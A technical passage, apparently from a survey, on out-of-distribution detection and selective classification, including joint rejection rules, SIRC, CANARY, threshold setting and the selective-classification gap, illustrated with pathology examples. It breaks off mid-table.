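
$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}$$

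where $R_{\text{in}}$ is the share of ID inputs it rejects and $R_{\text{out}}$ the share of OOD inputs it accepts. Detection is *learnable* if, for any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, the algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible risk with probability at least $1-\delta$. It is *uniformly* learnable if a fixed number of examples is enough for every pair of ID and OOD sources under consideration. It is *non-uniformly* learnable if the algorithm always finishes but may need far more examples for some pairs than for others.

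Without assumptions about the sources, neither guarantee is possible. Any finite set of training examples leaves gaps between them. In one possible world, ID inputs fill a gap, and in another, OOD inputs do. Both worlds can produce the same training data, so whatever the algorithm does with the gap, it will be wrong in one of them. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that the problem remains even if no input can come from both sources. They then examine which further assumptions help:

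| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A minimum distance $\tau$ between ID and OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a limited size |
| The ID or the OOD density changes smoothly, within a known limit | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a limited size |
| The ID region is convex (no holes or dents) | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
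| The ID region is convex and ID inputs have a density | Yes | No |

The easiest case to understand is the one with a minimum distance, where every OOD input is more than $\tau$ from every ID input. Anything within $\tau$ of a training example must then be ID, so the algorithm can accept those inputs and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and with enough examples it rejects few ID ones. This is the nearest-neighbour detector with $k = 1$ and threshold $\tau$.

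The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions if the data spread out in all of them. Covering a region ten times as wide as $\tau$ then takes roughly 10 examples in one dimension, 100 in two and $10^{50}$ in fifty. Features usually don't spread out in every dimension, which may be one reason the method works in practice.

The guarantee also applies only where the minimum distance exists. Pictures of cats and dogs differ, but their features overlapped in the three-class network, so no threshold on those features could work. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks happen to have favourable properties. Confirming that a new kind of input has those properties requires some examples of it.

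### A trained class in the OOD test set

The way a test set is built can also make benchmark results wrong. Balachandran found an extreme case while checking a detector that switches off parts of a network and measures how its features respond. On a set of scanned documents, with memos as the near-OOD class, the detector's AUROC was 0.326, meaning it rated a memo as more familiar than an ID document in about two thirds of comparisons.

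They were in fact familiar. The network had trained on memos, and the data used to set up the detector still included them. The detector had correctly treated them as ID, and the benchmark counted this as failure. Balachandran then deleted memos from the data, retrained the network and set up the detectors again:

| Method | Memos left in | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Response to switching off parts | 0.326 | 0.911 |
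| Mahalanobis distance | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Linear classifier trained to recognise memos | 1.000 | 0.985 |

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour AUROCs, 0.555 and 0.634, are more worrying than the 0.326 because they look like ordinary results on a difficult near-OOD class, whereas an AUROC well below 0.5 is an obvious warning.

Someone who suspects such a fault can check for it in several ways:

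1. Compare the class list of the OOD set with those of the training data and of the data used to set up the detector. For a pretrained network, check what is known about its earlier training data too.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the supposed OOD class from the ID data, using the network's features. If its AUROC is at least 0.95 while the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores both stay below 0.65, the network may have trained on that class. In Balachandran's tests, this rule caught 18 of 20 planted faults and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.
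3. Remove the suspected class from the data used to set up the detector, without retraining the network. In the planted cases, the better of the two distance scores was between 0.25 and 0.78 before removal and between 0.81 and 1.00 afterwards.
4. Retrain the network without the class. This takes the most compute, but it is the only one of these checks that makes the class truly new.
5. Look at a sample of the OOD images for objects from the ID classes. In some popular OOD sets, *In or Out?* found them in more than half of the images.

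The rule in the second check can't prove a fault by itself. Its one false alarm came from a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10, whose broad categories overlap with the classes the network was trained on. Balachandran also applied the rule to 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD image datasets, and it flagged only that pair. This fault therefore seems rare when the ID and OOD images come from separate datasets. The risk is greater when a team makes its own near-OOD test by setting aside one class from data its network has already used.

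## Combining error and novelty scores

A tissue classifier in daily use will receive both blurred patches from familiar laboratories and patches showing diseases it has no label for. Error scores such as MSP suit the blurred patches, and OOD detectors suit the unlabeled diseases. But the hospital makes only one decision about each patch, whether to accept the classifier's answer, so it has to combine the two kinds of score and decide how to weight them.

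### How far errors and OOD inputs overlap

OOD detectors already tend to flag a classifier's mistakes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024) tested four detectors on a CIFAR-10 classifier. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the correctly classified images, the weakest detector also accepted 37% of the OOD images and the strongest accepted 11%. Accepting 95% of the misclassified images required a much lower threshold, at which the same two detectors accepted 85% and 39% of the OOD images.

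LeVine and colleagues conclude that false alarms on ID images are concentrated on misclassified ones. This means that a misclassified image is more likely to be flagged, but correctly classified images can still make up a large share of the false alarms because errors are rare. Suppose a detector flags 5% of ID images, the classifier errs on 10% of them, and the detector is ten times as likely to flag an error as a right answer. It then flags about 26% of the errors and 2.6% of the right answers, so nearly half of its false alarms are correctly classified images.

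LeVine and colleagues' own detector learns from the mistakes the classifier makes during training, using them as stand-ins for OOD inputs. When they trained it on handwritten digits, its AUROC for detecting pictures of textures fell from 0.96 to 0.08 as training accuracy rose from 88% to 98%. They attribute the drop to having too few mistakes to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC was only 0.37 after the first epoch, when the network still got half of the training images wrong.

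In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the features of CIFAR-100 classifiers, without using labels. Misclassified test images tended to have less probable features than correctly classified ones, and the difference was statistically significant (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹³). A density model of the raw pixels also gave a statistically significant difference, but its scores for the two groups were almost indistinguishable, so significance alone doesn't make a score useful.

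The feature mixture detected errors about as well as temperature-scaled confidence on one network and less well on another. It was more useful for deliberately altered images, which the confidence scores did not reliably detect.

The overlap also distorts comparisons between detectors, because a test based on outlier labels counts a flagged ID mistake as a false alarm. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, show that a detector can improve on such a test by getting worse at finding errors. They compared the energy score with MSP on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Energy separated OOD images from ID images better overall, but it was no better at separating them from correctly classified ID images. Its advantage came from giving misclassified images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones.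 A system that should reject both errors and OOD inputs would do worse with energy than with MSP.

### From Chow's rule to a joint rule

The best way to combine the two kinds of risk follows from the costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and sending a patch to a pathologist costs $c_r$. If the classifier's chance of error on a patch is $r(x)$, accepting its answer has an expected cost of $r(x)$, so accepting is the cheaper choice whenever

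$$r(x) \leq c_r$$

This is *Chow's rule*, from 1970. With $c_r = 0.2$, the classifier should answer whenever it has at least an 80% chance of being right. If its probabilities are correct, this means answering when the MSP is at least 0.8.

Chow's rule assumes that every input is ID. Now suppose that a share $q$ of the inputs is OOD, that accepting one of these costs $c_o$, and that rejecting one costs nothing. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of ID and OOD inputs at $x$. The expected costs of the two decisions are then proportional to

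$$\text{accept: } (1-q)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,r(x) + q\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\,c_o, \qquad \text{reject: } (1-q)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,c_r$$

Dividing both by $(1-q)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the joint rule, which is to accept when

$$r(x) + c_o\,\frac{q}{1-q}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} \leq c_r$$

Suppose a patch has a 5% chance of error if it is ID, 10% of all patches are OOD, $c_o = 1$ and $c_r = 0.2$. If the density ratio is 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.05 + 0.056 = 0.106, and the system should accept the answer. If the ratio is 2, the left-hand side is 0.05 + 0.222 = 0.272, and it should reject.

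The second patch is probably ID, with only an 18% chance of being OOD, but the system should still reject it because the expected loss is 0.22 for accepting and 0.16 for rejecting. Because the risks of error and novelty add, a higher error probability lowers the maximum density ratio the system can accept, from 1.35 at an error probability of 0.05 to 0.45 at 0.15.

Two papers prove versions of this rule. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) derives it from costs like those above but also allows a cost for correctly rejecting an OOD input, so $c_o$ becomes the difference between the costs of accepting and rejecting one. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) reaches an equivalent rule and shows that it reduces to Chow's rule when OOD inputs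 carry no cost, and to a threshold on the density ratio when classification errors carry none. In both papers, the best label for an accepted input is the one that would be best without any OOD data, so developers can train the classifier as usual and add the rejection rule afterwards.

#### What goes wrong with one score

MSP estimates only $r(x)$, and Narasimhan and colleagues show that it can fail badly when new classes appear, because the probabilities still sum to one over the known labels. Suppose a patch has an 18% chance of being tumour, a 2% chance of being normal and an 80% chance of showing a disease with no label. An otherwise perfect classifier trained only on the first two labels will assign them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the patch's MSP is 0.9. A second patch has a 55% chance of being tumour and a 45% chance of being normal, so its MSP is 0.55. MSP therefore ranks the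 first patch as more likely to be classified correctly, although "tumour" has an 18% chance of being right for the first patch and a 55% chance for the second.

The density ratio alone isn't enough either. Franc and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data in which the true probabilities are known. Each input is a single number from one of three classes, and the OOD inputs cluster around the centre of one class, where the classifier is fairly confident. Every score had to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs:

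| Score | Error rate on accepted ID inputs | AUROC, ID against OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Error probability only | Cannot meet the limits | 0.76 |
| Density ratio only | 15.7% | 0.88 |
| Error probability + 0.2 × density ratio | 14.3% | 0.86 |
| Sum with the best weight | 13.3% | 0.88 |

The density ratio has as high an AUROC for OOD detection as the best sum, and a higher one than the fixed sum, but it leads to more errors than either. The two rankings can differ because this AUROC doesn't depend on whether the accepted answers are right.

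### SIRC

The joint rule requires $p_{\text{out}}$, which developers rarely know. Xia and Bouganis had already proposed a combination that needs only ID data, called SIRC (softmax information retaining combination). It starts from the classifier's doubt, $1 - \text{MSP}$, and multiplies it by a factor that grows when an input looks unfamiliar:

$$\text{risk}(x) = \big(1-\text{MSP}(x)\big)\Big(1+e^{-b\,(t(x)-a)}\Big)$$

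Here $t(x)$ is a familiarity score that is low for OOD inputs. Xia and Bouganis tried two such scores: the overall size of the features, and minus the size of the part of the features outside their main directions, which ViM also uses. They set $a$ to three standard deviations below the mean of $t$ on ID data, and $b$ to one divided by that standard deviation.

Suppose three patches each have an MSP of 0.9. The first has average familiarity, so its factor is 1.05 and its risk score is 0.105. The second is three standard deviations below average, which gives a factor of 2 and a score of 0.20. The third is five below, which gives a factor of 8.4 and a score of 0.84. The factor hardly varies among patches of ordinary familiarity, so SIRC ranks them almost as MSP does and is about as good at finding errors.

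The drawback of multiplication is that a very unfamiliar input can still be accepted when the classifier is very confident. If the third patch had an MSP of 0.999, its score would be 0.0084, lower than the 0.0105 of an average patch with an MSP of 0.99. The joint rule adds the novelty term instead of multiplying by it, so high confidence can't cancel it.

For this reason, Narasimhan and colleagues replace SIRC's product with a sum, while using the same familiarity scores. They tested both on a large ImageNet classifier, with equal numbers of ID and OOD images and a cost for accepting an OOD image three times that of an ordinary error. The table gives the average cost per accepted image over all rejection rates, for four of their eight OOD datasets (lower is better):

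| Score | Places | CelebA | Textures | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.227 | 0.241 | 0.220 | 0.325 |
| SIRC, feature size | 0.222 | 0.248 | 0.226 | 0.313 |
| SIRC, part outside main directions | 0.211 | 0.178 | 0.219 | 0.327 |
| Sum, feature size | 0.261 | 0.337 | 0.270 | 0.333 |
| Sum, part outside main directions | 0.191 | 0.145 | 0.252 | 0.378 |

The sum gave both the best and the worst results. It beat MSP on five of the eight datasets, sometimes by a wide margin, when it used the part outside the main directions, but it was worse than MSP on all eight when it used feature size. SIRC's gains over MSP were smaller, but it was never more than 0.007 worse.

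These results are consistent with the theory, which favours the sum only when the second score is the true density ratio. That ratio is close to zero for most ID inputs, so it barely affects the sum. The size of the features, however, varies among ID images, and adding it disturbs MSP's ranking. SIRC's exponential suppresses this variation. SIRC is therefore less risky with an untested familiarity score, but the sum is better if a team can estimate the density ratio well.

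### Two thresholds instead of one

A simpler approach is to keep the scores separate and accept an answer only if each passes its own threshold. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, call this *double scoring*. It can accept inputs that the joint rule would reject. In the earlier example, a patch with error and novelty terms of 0.15 each would pass two separate thresholds of 0.2, even though its total risk of 0.30 is too high.

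Li and colleagues propose two measures for comparing such systems. The first, DS-F1, combines precision, the share of accepted inputs that are ID and correctly classified, with recall, the number of those inputs as a share of all ID inputs:

$$\text{DS-F1} = \max_{\tau_{\text{OOD}},\,\tau_{\text{ID}}} \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a test set has 40 OOD inputs and 100 ID inputs, 80 of which the classifier gets right. If one pair of thresholds accepts 70 correctly classified ID inputs, 5 misclassified ones and 10 OOD inputs, precision is 70/85, recall is 70/100 and the F1 score is 0.76. Recall can't exceed 0.80, so a more accurate classifier has an advantage before any inputs are rejected.

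The second measure, DS-AURC, extends AURC in the same way. It counts each accepted OOD input as an error, finds the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk at each level of ID coverage, and averages those risks.

By construction, neither measure can be worse for two scores than for one of them alone. Setting the OOD threshold so low that everything passes leaves the MSP threshold by itself, and the search over pairs includes that case. An improvement in DS-F1 therefore matters only if it is large. Li and colleagues combined MSP with many OOD detectors on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and a DeiT-B, a vision transformer, trained on ImageNet. The table compares MSP alone with the best partner for each measure:

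| Classifier and OOD data | F1, MSP | Best DS-F1 | DS-AURC, MSP | Best DS-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 67.4% | 67.7% | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 57.0% | 59.2% | 0.368 | 0.313 |
| ImageNet, near | 70.6% | 70.7% | 0.241 | 0.226 |
| ImageNet, far | 79.1% | 79.6% | 0.098 | 0.077 |

Adding a second score to MSP reduced DS-AURC by 15% to 21% on far-OOD data. On near-OOD data, it reduced DS-AURC by only 3% to 6% and hardly changed DS-F1. These figures are optimistic because they use the second score that performed best on the test data. Replacing MSP with an OOD detector usually gave worse results than combining the two. On ImageNet with near-OOD data, energy alone had an AURC of 0.356, compared with 0.241 for MSP.

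Franc and colleagues had earlier tested a weighted sum of MSP and the nearest-neighbour distance, choosing the best weight in a similar way. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the sum ranked errors as well as MSP did and detected OOD images as well as the distance did. The error rate on accepted images fell from 0.68% with MSP to 0.65% with the sum, a difference of only a couple of mistakes among several thousand images.

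#### Thresholds chosen on the wrong OOD data

DS-F1 describes the best thresholds for the test data, but a deployed system has to choose its thresholds beforehand. Li and colleagues tested this by choosing thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and applying them to a test with handwritten digits instead. (F1 depends on the mix of inputs, so these scores aren't comparable with those above.)

| Scores used | F1, thresholds from CIFAR-10 | F1, best thresholds for digits |
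|---|---|---|
| MSP only | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| OOD score only | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

Using both scores still improved on the better single score by 1.1 points. Adding the OOD score lowered the best MSP threshold from 0.93 to 0.37, because the OOD score could reject most of the digits on its own and the stricter MSP threshold would have needlessly rejected many correct answers. But choosing the thresholds on the wrong OOD data lost 5.9 points.

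#### Changing the training instead

Li and colleagues also present SURE+, a simplified version of an earlier method for training classifiers called SURE. It trains on blended images and images with heavily altered pixels, looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss, and keeps a running average of the weights. Training requires no OOD examples.

SURE+ raised the CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With MSP as the only score, F1 rose from 67.4% to 70.7% on near-OOD data and from 57.0% to 61.4% on far-OOD data, more than any second score achieved with ordinary training. Part of this gain comes directly from the higher accuracy, which raises recall. But higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better system, since SURE raised accuracy to 80.6% and lowered far-OOD F1 to 53.1%.

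On near-OOD data for ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance worked better with PixMix, a simpler training method, than with SURE+ (DS-AURC of 0.140 compared with 0.155).

### CANARY, step by step

The methods so far use novelty as a reason to reject an input. An input's features can also reveal an ordinary error, if they are unusual for the predicted class. Shin and Kim use this idea in CANARY, which improves MSP without retraining the classifier or using OOD data.

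Feature distances add little to MSP because they mostly measure how clearly an input belongs to its class, which MSP already measures. Measuring the distance to the predicted class instead of to the whole training set raised AUROC for errors by 5.6 percentage points when the distance was the only score, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with MSP. CANARY therefore removes the feature directions that separate the classes and uses what remains.

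1. **Compute the residual.** Take the features of all correctly classified training images and find the 512 directions in which they vary most. For a new input with features $h$, subtract the mean $\mu$ and remove those directions, which form the columns of $V$: $\rho(x) = (I - VV^\top)(h-\mu)$. A ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so 256 dimensions remain.
2. **Measure the distance to the predicted class.** Compare the residual with those of correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and take the distance to the 100th nearest.
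3. **Convert both scores to percentiles.** Let $s_\rho$ be the share of correctly classified validation images that have a larger distance than the new input. Let $s_m$ be the new input's MSP percentile among the same images. Both are now between 0 and 1, and low values are suspicious.
4. **Combine them.** The final score is $S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_\rho$. Shin and Kim choose the weight $w$ on ordinary validation images and then keep it fixed.

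Suppose $w$ is 0.9. One image has a confidence percentile of $s_m = 0.60$, but its residual is farther from its predicted class than those of 98% of the validation images, so $s_\rho = 0.02$ and the combined score is −0.85. Another image has a lower confidence percentile, $s_m = 0.45$, but a typical residual, $s_\rho = 0.50$, so its combined score is −0.79. CANARY therefore ranks the second image as safer than the first, the reverse of MSP's ranking.

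The nearest-neighbour distance in the second step does not assume a particular distribution for the residuals, which were close to Gaussian in some networks and had much heavier tails in others. No single formula suited both. On natural shifts such as ImageNet-A, distance to the whole training set helped less than distance to the predicted class, and it made one network's ranking worse.

Shin and Kim tested CANARY in 385 settings, each pairing one of five networks with one kind of shifted data. It matched or improved on MSP in 382 of them by excess AURC and in 379 by AUROC, and the largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002. Unlike DS-F1's, this result isn't guaranteed by construction, because the weight was fixed before the test. But a method that barely changes MSP will match it almost everywhere, and the settings aren't independent, since many use related corruptions of the same photographs.

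Many of the gains are small. On two versions of ViT-B/16, CANARY raised AUROC by 0.42 percentage points for the version where MSP worked less well and by 0.08 points for the other. With a gain of 0.42 points, CANARY orders about four more pairs in every thousand correctly. The gains were largest for networks with a poor MSP and for natural shifts, such as the unusual viewpoints in ObjectNet. A team can therefore check MSP's AUROC on its own validation data first. If it is already high, CANARY will probably add little.

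CANARY also addresses a narrower problem than the joint rule. Shin and Kim tested it on inputs whose correct label is in the list, so their results don't show how well it would reject new classes.

### Setting thresholds when the OOD share is unknown

The joint rule depends on $q$, the share of OOD inputs, and Xia and Bouganis point out that this share is outside the developer's control. It can matter a great deal. For the patch with a 5% chance of error and the same costs as before, the highest acceptable density ratio is:

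| OOD share | Highest acceptable density ratio |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14.9 |
| 10% | 1.35 |
| 30% | 0.35 |

One solution is to fix the share of ID inputs that the system must accept. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, minimise a weighted sum of two quantities, the error rate on accepted ID inputs and the share of OOD inputs accepted, with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. If the system must accept at least a share $\phi$ of ID inputs, the best score is

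$$s(x) = r(x) + \frac{\alpha\,\phi}{1-\alpha}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

and the developer sets the threshold so that a share $\phi$ of ID validation inputs pass. Neither step requires $q$. The drawback is that with $\phi = 0.9$ the system rejects a tenth of ID inputs even in a week with no OOD inputs at all.

Choosing $\alpha$ also raises much of the original question again. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\phi = 0.9$, the density ratio gets a weight of 0.9. In the cost-based rule with $c_o = 1$, that weight would be right if 47% of inputs were OOD. A developer who expects about 10% would need an $\alpha$ near 0.11.

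A hospital that knows how many patches its pathologists can check can instead rank recent patches by risk and reject, for example, the riskiest 15%. Narasimhan and colleagues use such a budget in their experiments. The budget keeps the workload fixed, but the error rate on accepted patches will rise whenever more OOD patches arrive.

#### Estimating the share from unlabelled inputs

Inputs that the system has already received contain information about both $q$ and the density ratio. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 training patches and 10,000 unlabelled patches from recent use, of which 20% are OOD. A second classifier learns to tell the two sets apart. Since 80% of the recent patches come from the ID source, the odds that a patch belongs to the recent set are

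$$0.8 + 0.2\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

Odds of 1.2 therefore mean a density ratio of 2, and odds of 0.9 mean a ratio of 0.5. The odds can't fall below 0.8, and we can calculate the OOD share from that minimum if some patches are clearly ID. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate the minimum from a set of inputs known to be ID. POSCOD, the method of Franc and colleagues, learns it along with the second classifier.

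On SSB-hard, a near-OOD dataset for ImageNet, POSCOD reduced the weighted risk to 6.4%, averaged over all values of $\phi$ with $\alpha = 0.5$, compared with 17.5% for MSP and 17.0% for the best combination of existing scores that Franc and colleagues list. This gain is much larger than that of any combination built from ID data alone, but the conditions were favourable because the unlabelled data came from the same OOD source as the test images, and half of them were OOD.

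A combination learned from OOD examples can lose its advantage when the OOD images at test time come from a different source. When Narasimhan and colleagues trained with one collection of OOD images and tested on others, combinations that used only ID data often did better than the learned one. When the sources matched, the learned combination was usually best, even if only 10% of the unlabelled images were OOD.

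The estimate also treats every difference between the two sets as novelty. If a laboratory changes its stain, the second classifier will detect the new colour, and the system may start rejecting patches that the first classifier still labels correctly. If the share of tumour patches rises, the system may likewise start rejecting correctly labelled tumour patches.

Labelling a small random sample of recent inputs guards against this. If a pathologist checks 200 patches and finds that 10 show something outside the list of labels, the OOD share is about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3% to 9%. The hospital can then apply the joint rule at both ends of the interval. If a patch gets the same decision at both ends, the exact share doesn't affect it. A pathologist can check the patches whose decisions differ.

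## Working out why errors go undetected

A hospital that combines its scores well and chooses its thresholds carefully will still accept some wrong answers. The patches may be ambiguous, the classifier may be too weak, or its confidence may rank the patches badly. Each cause has a different remedy, so it helps to know how much each contributes.

### The selective-classification gap

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a classifier with an imaginary one that gives the same answers but abstains with perfect hindsight, accepting every right answer before any wrong one. If the overall accuracy is $a$, this ideal has an accuracy of $\min(1, a/c)$ on accepted inputs at coverage $c$. The *selective-classification gap* is the distance between the ideal and the real accuracy on accepted inputs:

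$$\Delta(c) = \min(1, a/c) - \text{acc}(c)$$

In the ten-patch example of a risk-coverage curve, the classifier got seven patches right. At 80% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 7/8 and the actual accuracy is 6/8, so the gap is 0.125. The excess AURC is the average of this gap over all coverage levels.

Rabanser and Papernot show that several sources of error together limit the size of the gap:

| Source | What goes wrong | How to estimate it |
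|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | The accepted inputs don't fully determine their labels | Collect several labels for each input |
| Model limits | The classifier picks a less likely label where a better one would pick the most likely | Train a stronger model and see how far the error rate falls |
| Ranking error | Confidence puts riskier answers above safer ones | Train a second model to predict the mistakes |
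| Sampling noise | The test set is too small to measure accuracy precisely | Compute confidence intervals, or resample the test set |
| Shift and incomplete training | The inputs come from a new source, or training stopped too early | Label a sample from the new source; check whether the training loss was still falling |

To define the first three more exactly, let $q(x)$ be the true probability that the classifier's answer on $x$ is right, and $m(x)$ the same probability for the best possible classifier. Let $A$ be the set of accepted inputs, and $A^*$ the set of the same size with the highest values of $q$. Then

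$$\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} = \mathbb{E}[1-m \mid A], \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{model}} = \mathbb{E}[m-q \mid A], \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} = \mathbb{E}[q \mid A^*] - \mathbb{E}[q \mid A]$$

(Rabanser and Papernot print a different formula for the model term, which gives 1 instead of 0 for some answers that are certain and correct. The version above matches their description of it.)

Suppose a hospital receives three kinds of patch, and no classifier could tell apart the patches within a kind:

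| Kind of patch | Share | Best possible accuracy | This classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blurred | 25% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Badly stained | 25% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The classifier is confident on the clear and badly stained patches but unsure about the blurred ones, so at 75% coverage it accepts the first two groups and classifies 80% of those patches correctly. Its overall accuracy is 77.5%, so choosing the patches with perfect hindsight would give 100% accuracy at this coverage, which is 0.20 above the actual accuracy. Accepting the blurred patches instead of the badly stained ones would have given 90%, so the ranking error is 0.10. The Bayes noise in the accepted patches is 0.13 and the model term is 0.07.

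The three terms add up to 0.30, although the gap is only 0.20. The Bayes and model terms alone always add up to the whole error rate on accepted inputs, which is never smaller than the gap. The terms are therefore more useful as a checklist of causes than as a breakdown of the gap. The gap equals the ranking error plus the shortfall that would remain even with the best ranking computable from the inputs, and each is 0.10 here.

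The estimates in the first table have limits too. Repeated labels measure Bayes noise only if the annotators see the same image as the classifier, which was the difficulty with the shrunken CIFAR-10 photographs. A stronger model gives only a lower bound on the model term, because an even stronger one might do better. A statistical test can detect that the inputs have changed but not whether the ranking has become worse, so checking the ranking requires labelling some new inputs. Quadrupling the test set halves the sampling noise. This noise also affects the threshold. If developers choose a threshold for 80% coverage using 250 inputs, the true coverage will typically differ from 80% by about 2.5 percentage points.

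### Why rescaling confidence doesn't fix the ranking

Many calibration methods replace each confidence $s$ with a new value $\phi(s)$. If $\phi$ is strictly increasing, $s(x_1) > s(x_2)$ implies $\phi(s(x_1)) > \phi(s(x_2))$, so the inputs stay in the same order. At every level of coverage, the system therefore accepts the same inputs and makes the same errors. This is why halving the six scores in the earlier example left the AUROC at 0.75.

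A function with flat stretches can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning gives all inputs in a confidence bin the same value, so a system that needs to accept only some of them has to choose at random. Rabanser and Papernot therefore advise against binning for abstention. They also advise against vector scaling, which adjusts the logits of each class separately. They base this advice on experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues (2024), in which these methods consistently lowered AUROC. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), had recommended both kinds of method a few months earlier.

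Temperature scaling is a partial exception. With two labels it can't change the ranking, but with three or more it can, because MSP depends on all the logits. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs:

| Logits | MSP at $T=1$ | MSP at $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

Raising the temperature from $T=1$ to $T=3$ reverses the confidence ranking of any two inputs whose confidences cross once along the way. The paper argues that such swaps are very rare because two inputs have exactly equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weak because the change passes through every temperature in between. Only experiments can show how many pairs swap.

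Experiments disagree on how temperature scaling affects the detection of errors. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) compared 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling greatly improved the ones that had performed poorly. The classifiers whose AUROC rose tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, which makes predictions more confident. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) reports that ordinary temperature scaling improved calibration but made it harder to reject errors. In more recent tests by Kalita and Singh, the average AUROC didn't change. Developers should therefore measure AUROC again after applying temperature scaling.

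### Experiments on the gap

Rabanser and Papernot trained three networks on CIFAR-100 and compared MSP with three alternatives. One was temperature scaling. Another was *self-adaptive training*, which adds an "abstain" label and relabels uncertain examples during training. The third was an ensemble of five networks. Each cell gives the average gap, then the *expected calibration error*, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins:

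| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the small network's calibration error but barely changed its gap. This comparison isolates the effect of calibration, because temperature scaling never changes the network's answers. The ensemble reduced the gap by 16% to 24%, but Rabanser and Papernot too readily attribute this to better ranking. An ensemble also gives different answers from a single network, and a change in accuracy can by itself alter the excess AURC. They acknowledge this problem for methods that change the training.

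Replacing the small network with a ResNet-18 reduced the gap far more than any change of method did. A team with a weak classifier may gain more from a better network than from a better confidence score. But Rabanser and Papernot cite earlier findings that pretraining sometimes makes abstention less effective, and that heavily altering training images can do the same for minority classes.

To study Bayes noise, they sorted CIFAR images by how much human annotators disagreed about them. Accuracy at a given coverage was lower on images with more disagreement. They also tested a small version of Gemma 3, a 2025 language model from Google, on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. The average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. They chose these quarters by how far people and language models agreed, so the "noisiest" quarter may include questions with clear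 answers that language models tend to get wrong. That would be a limit of the models, not Bayes noise.

Distribution shift also widened the gap. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it grew from 0.004 on ordinary images to 0.106 on the most heavily corrupted ones. Some increase is expected, because a classifier that makes more errors has more of them to rank badly. But accuracy on the accepted images also fell further below what could have been achieved by knowing which predictions were wrong, so abstaining became less effective as errors became more common.

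### When a second model can predict the loss

Ranking error is the part of the gap that a better score could remove without changing any answers. One way to look for it is to train a second model to predict how badly the classifier will do on each input. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) shows when such a model can succeed.

With two labels, 0 and 1, a predictor gives each input a probability $p$ of having label 1. Its squared loss on an input with label $y$ is $(y-p)^2$. If $p$ is the true probability, the expected loss is $p(1-p)$, so this is the predictor's own estimate of its loss. A *loss predictor* is a second model that also estimates the loss, using the prediction and perhaps the input or the network's features. Its *advantage* is how much lower its mean squared error is than that of the predictor's own estimate.

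Suppose a predictor gives every patient a probability of 0.9 of responding to a treatment. In 80% of patients the true rate is 0.98, and in the other 20% it is 0.58:

| Group | Share | Stated probability | True rate | Loss the predictor expects | Real average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 80% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.026 |
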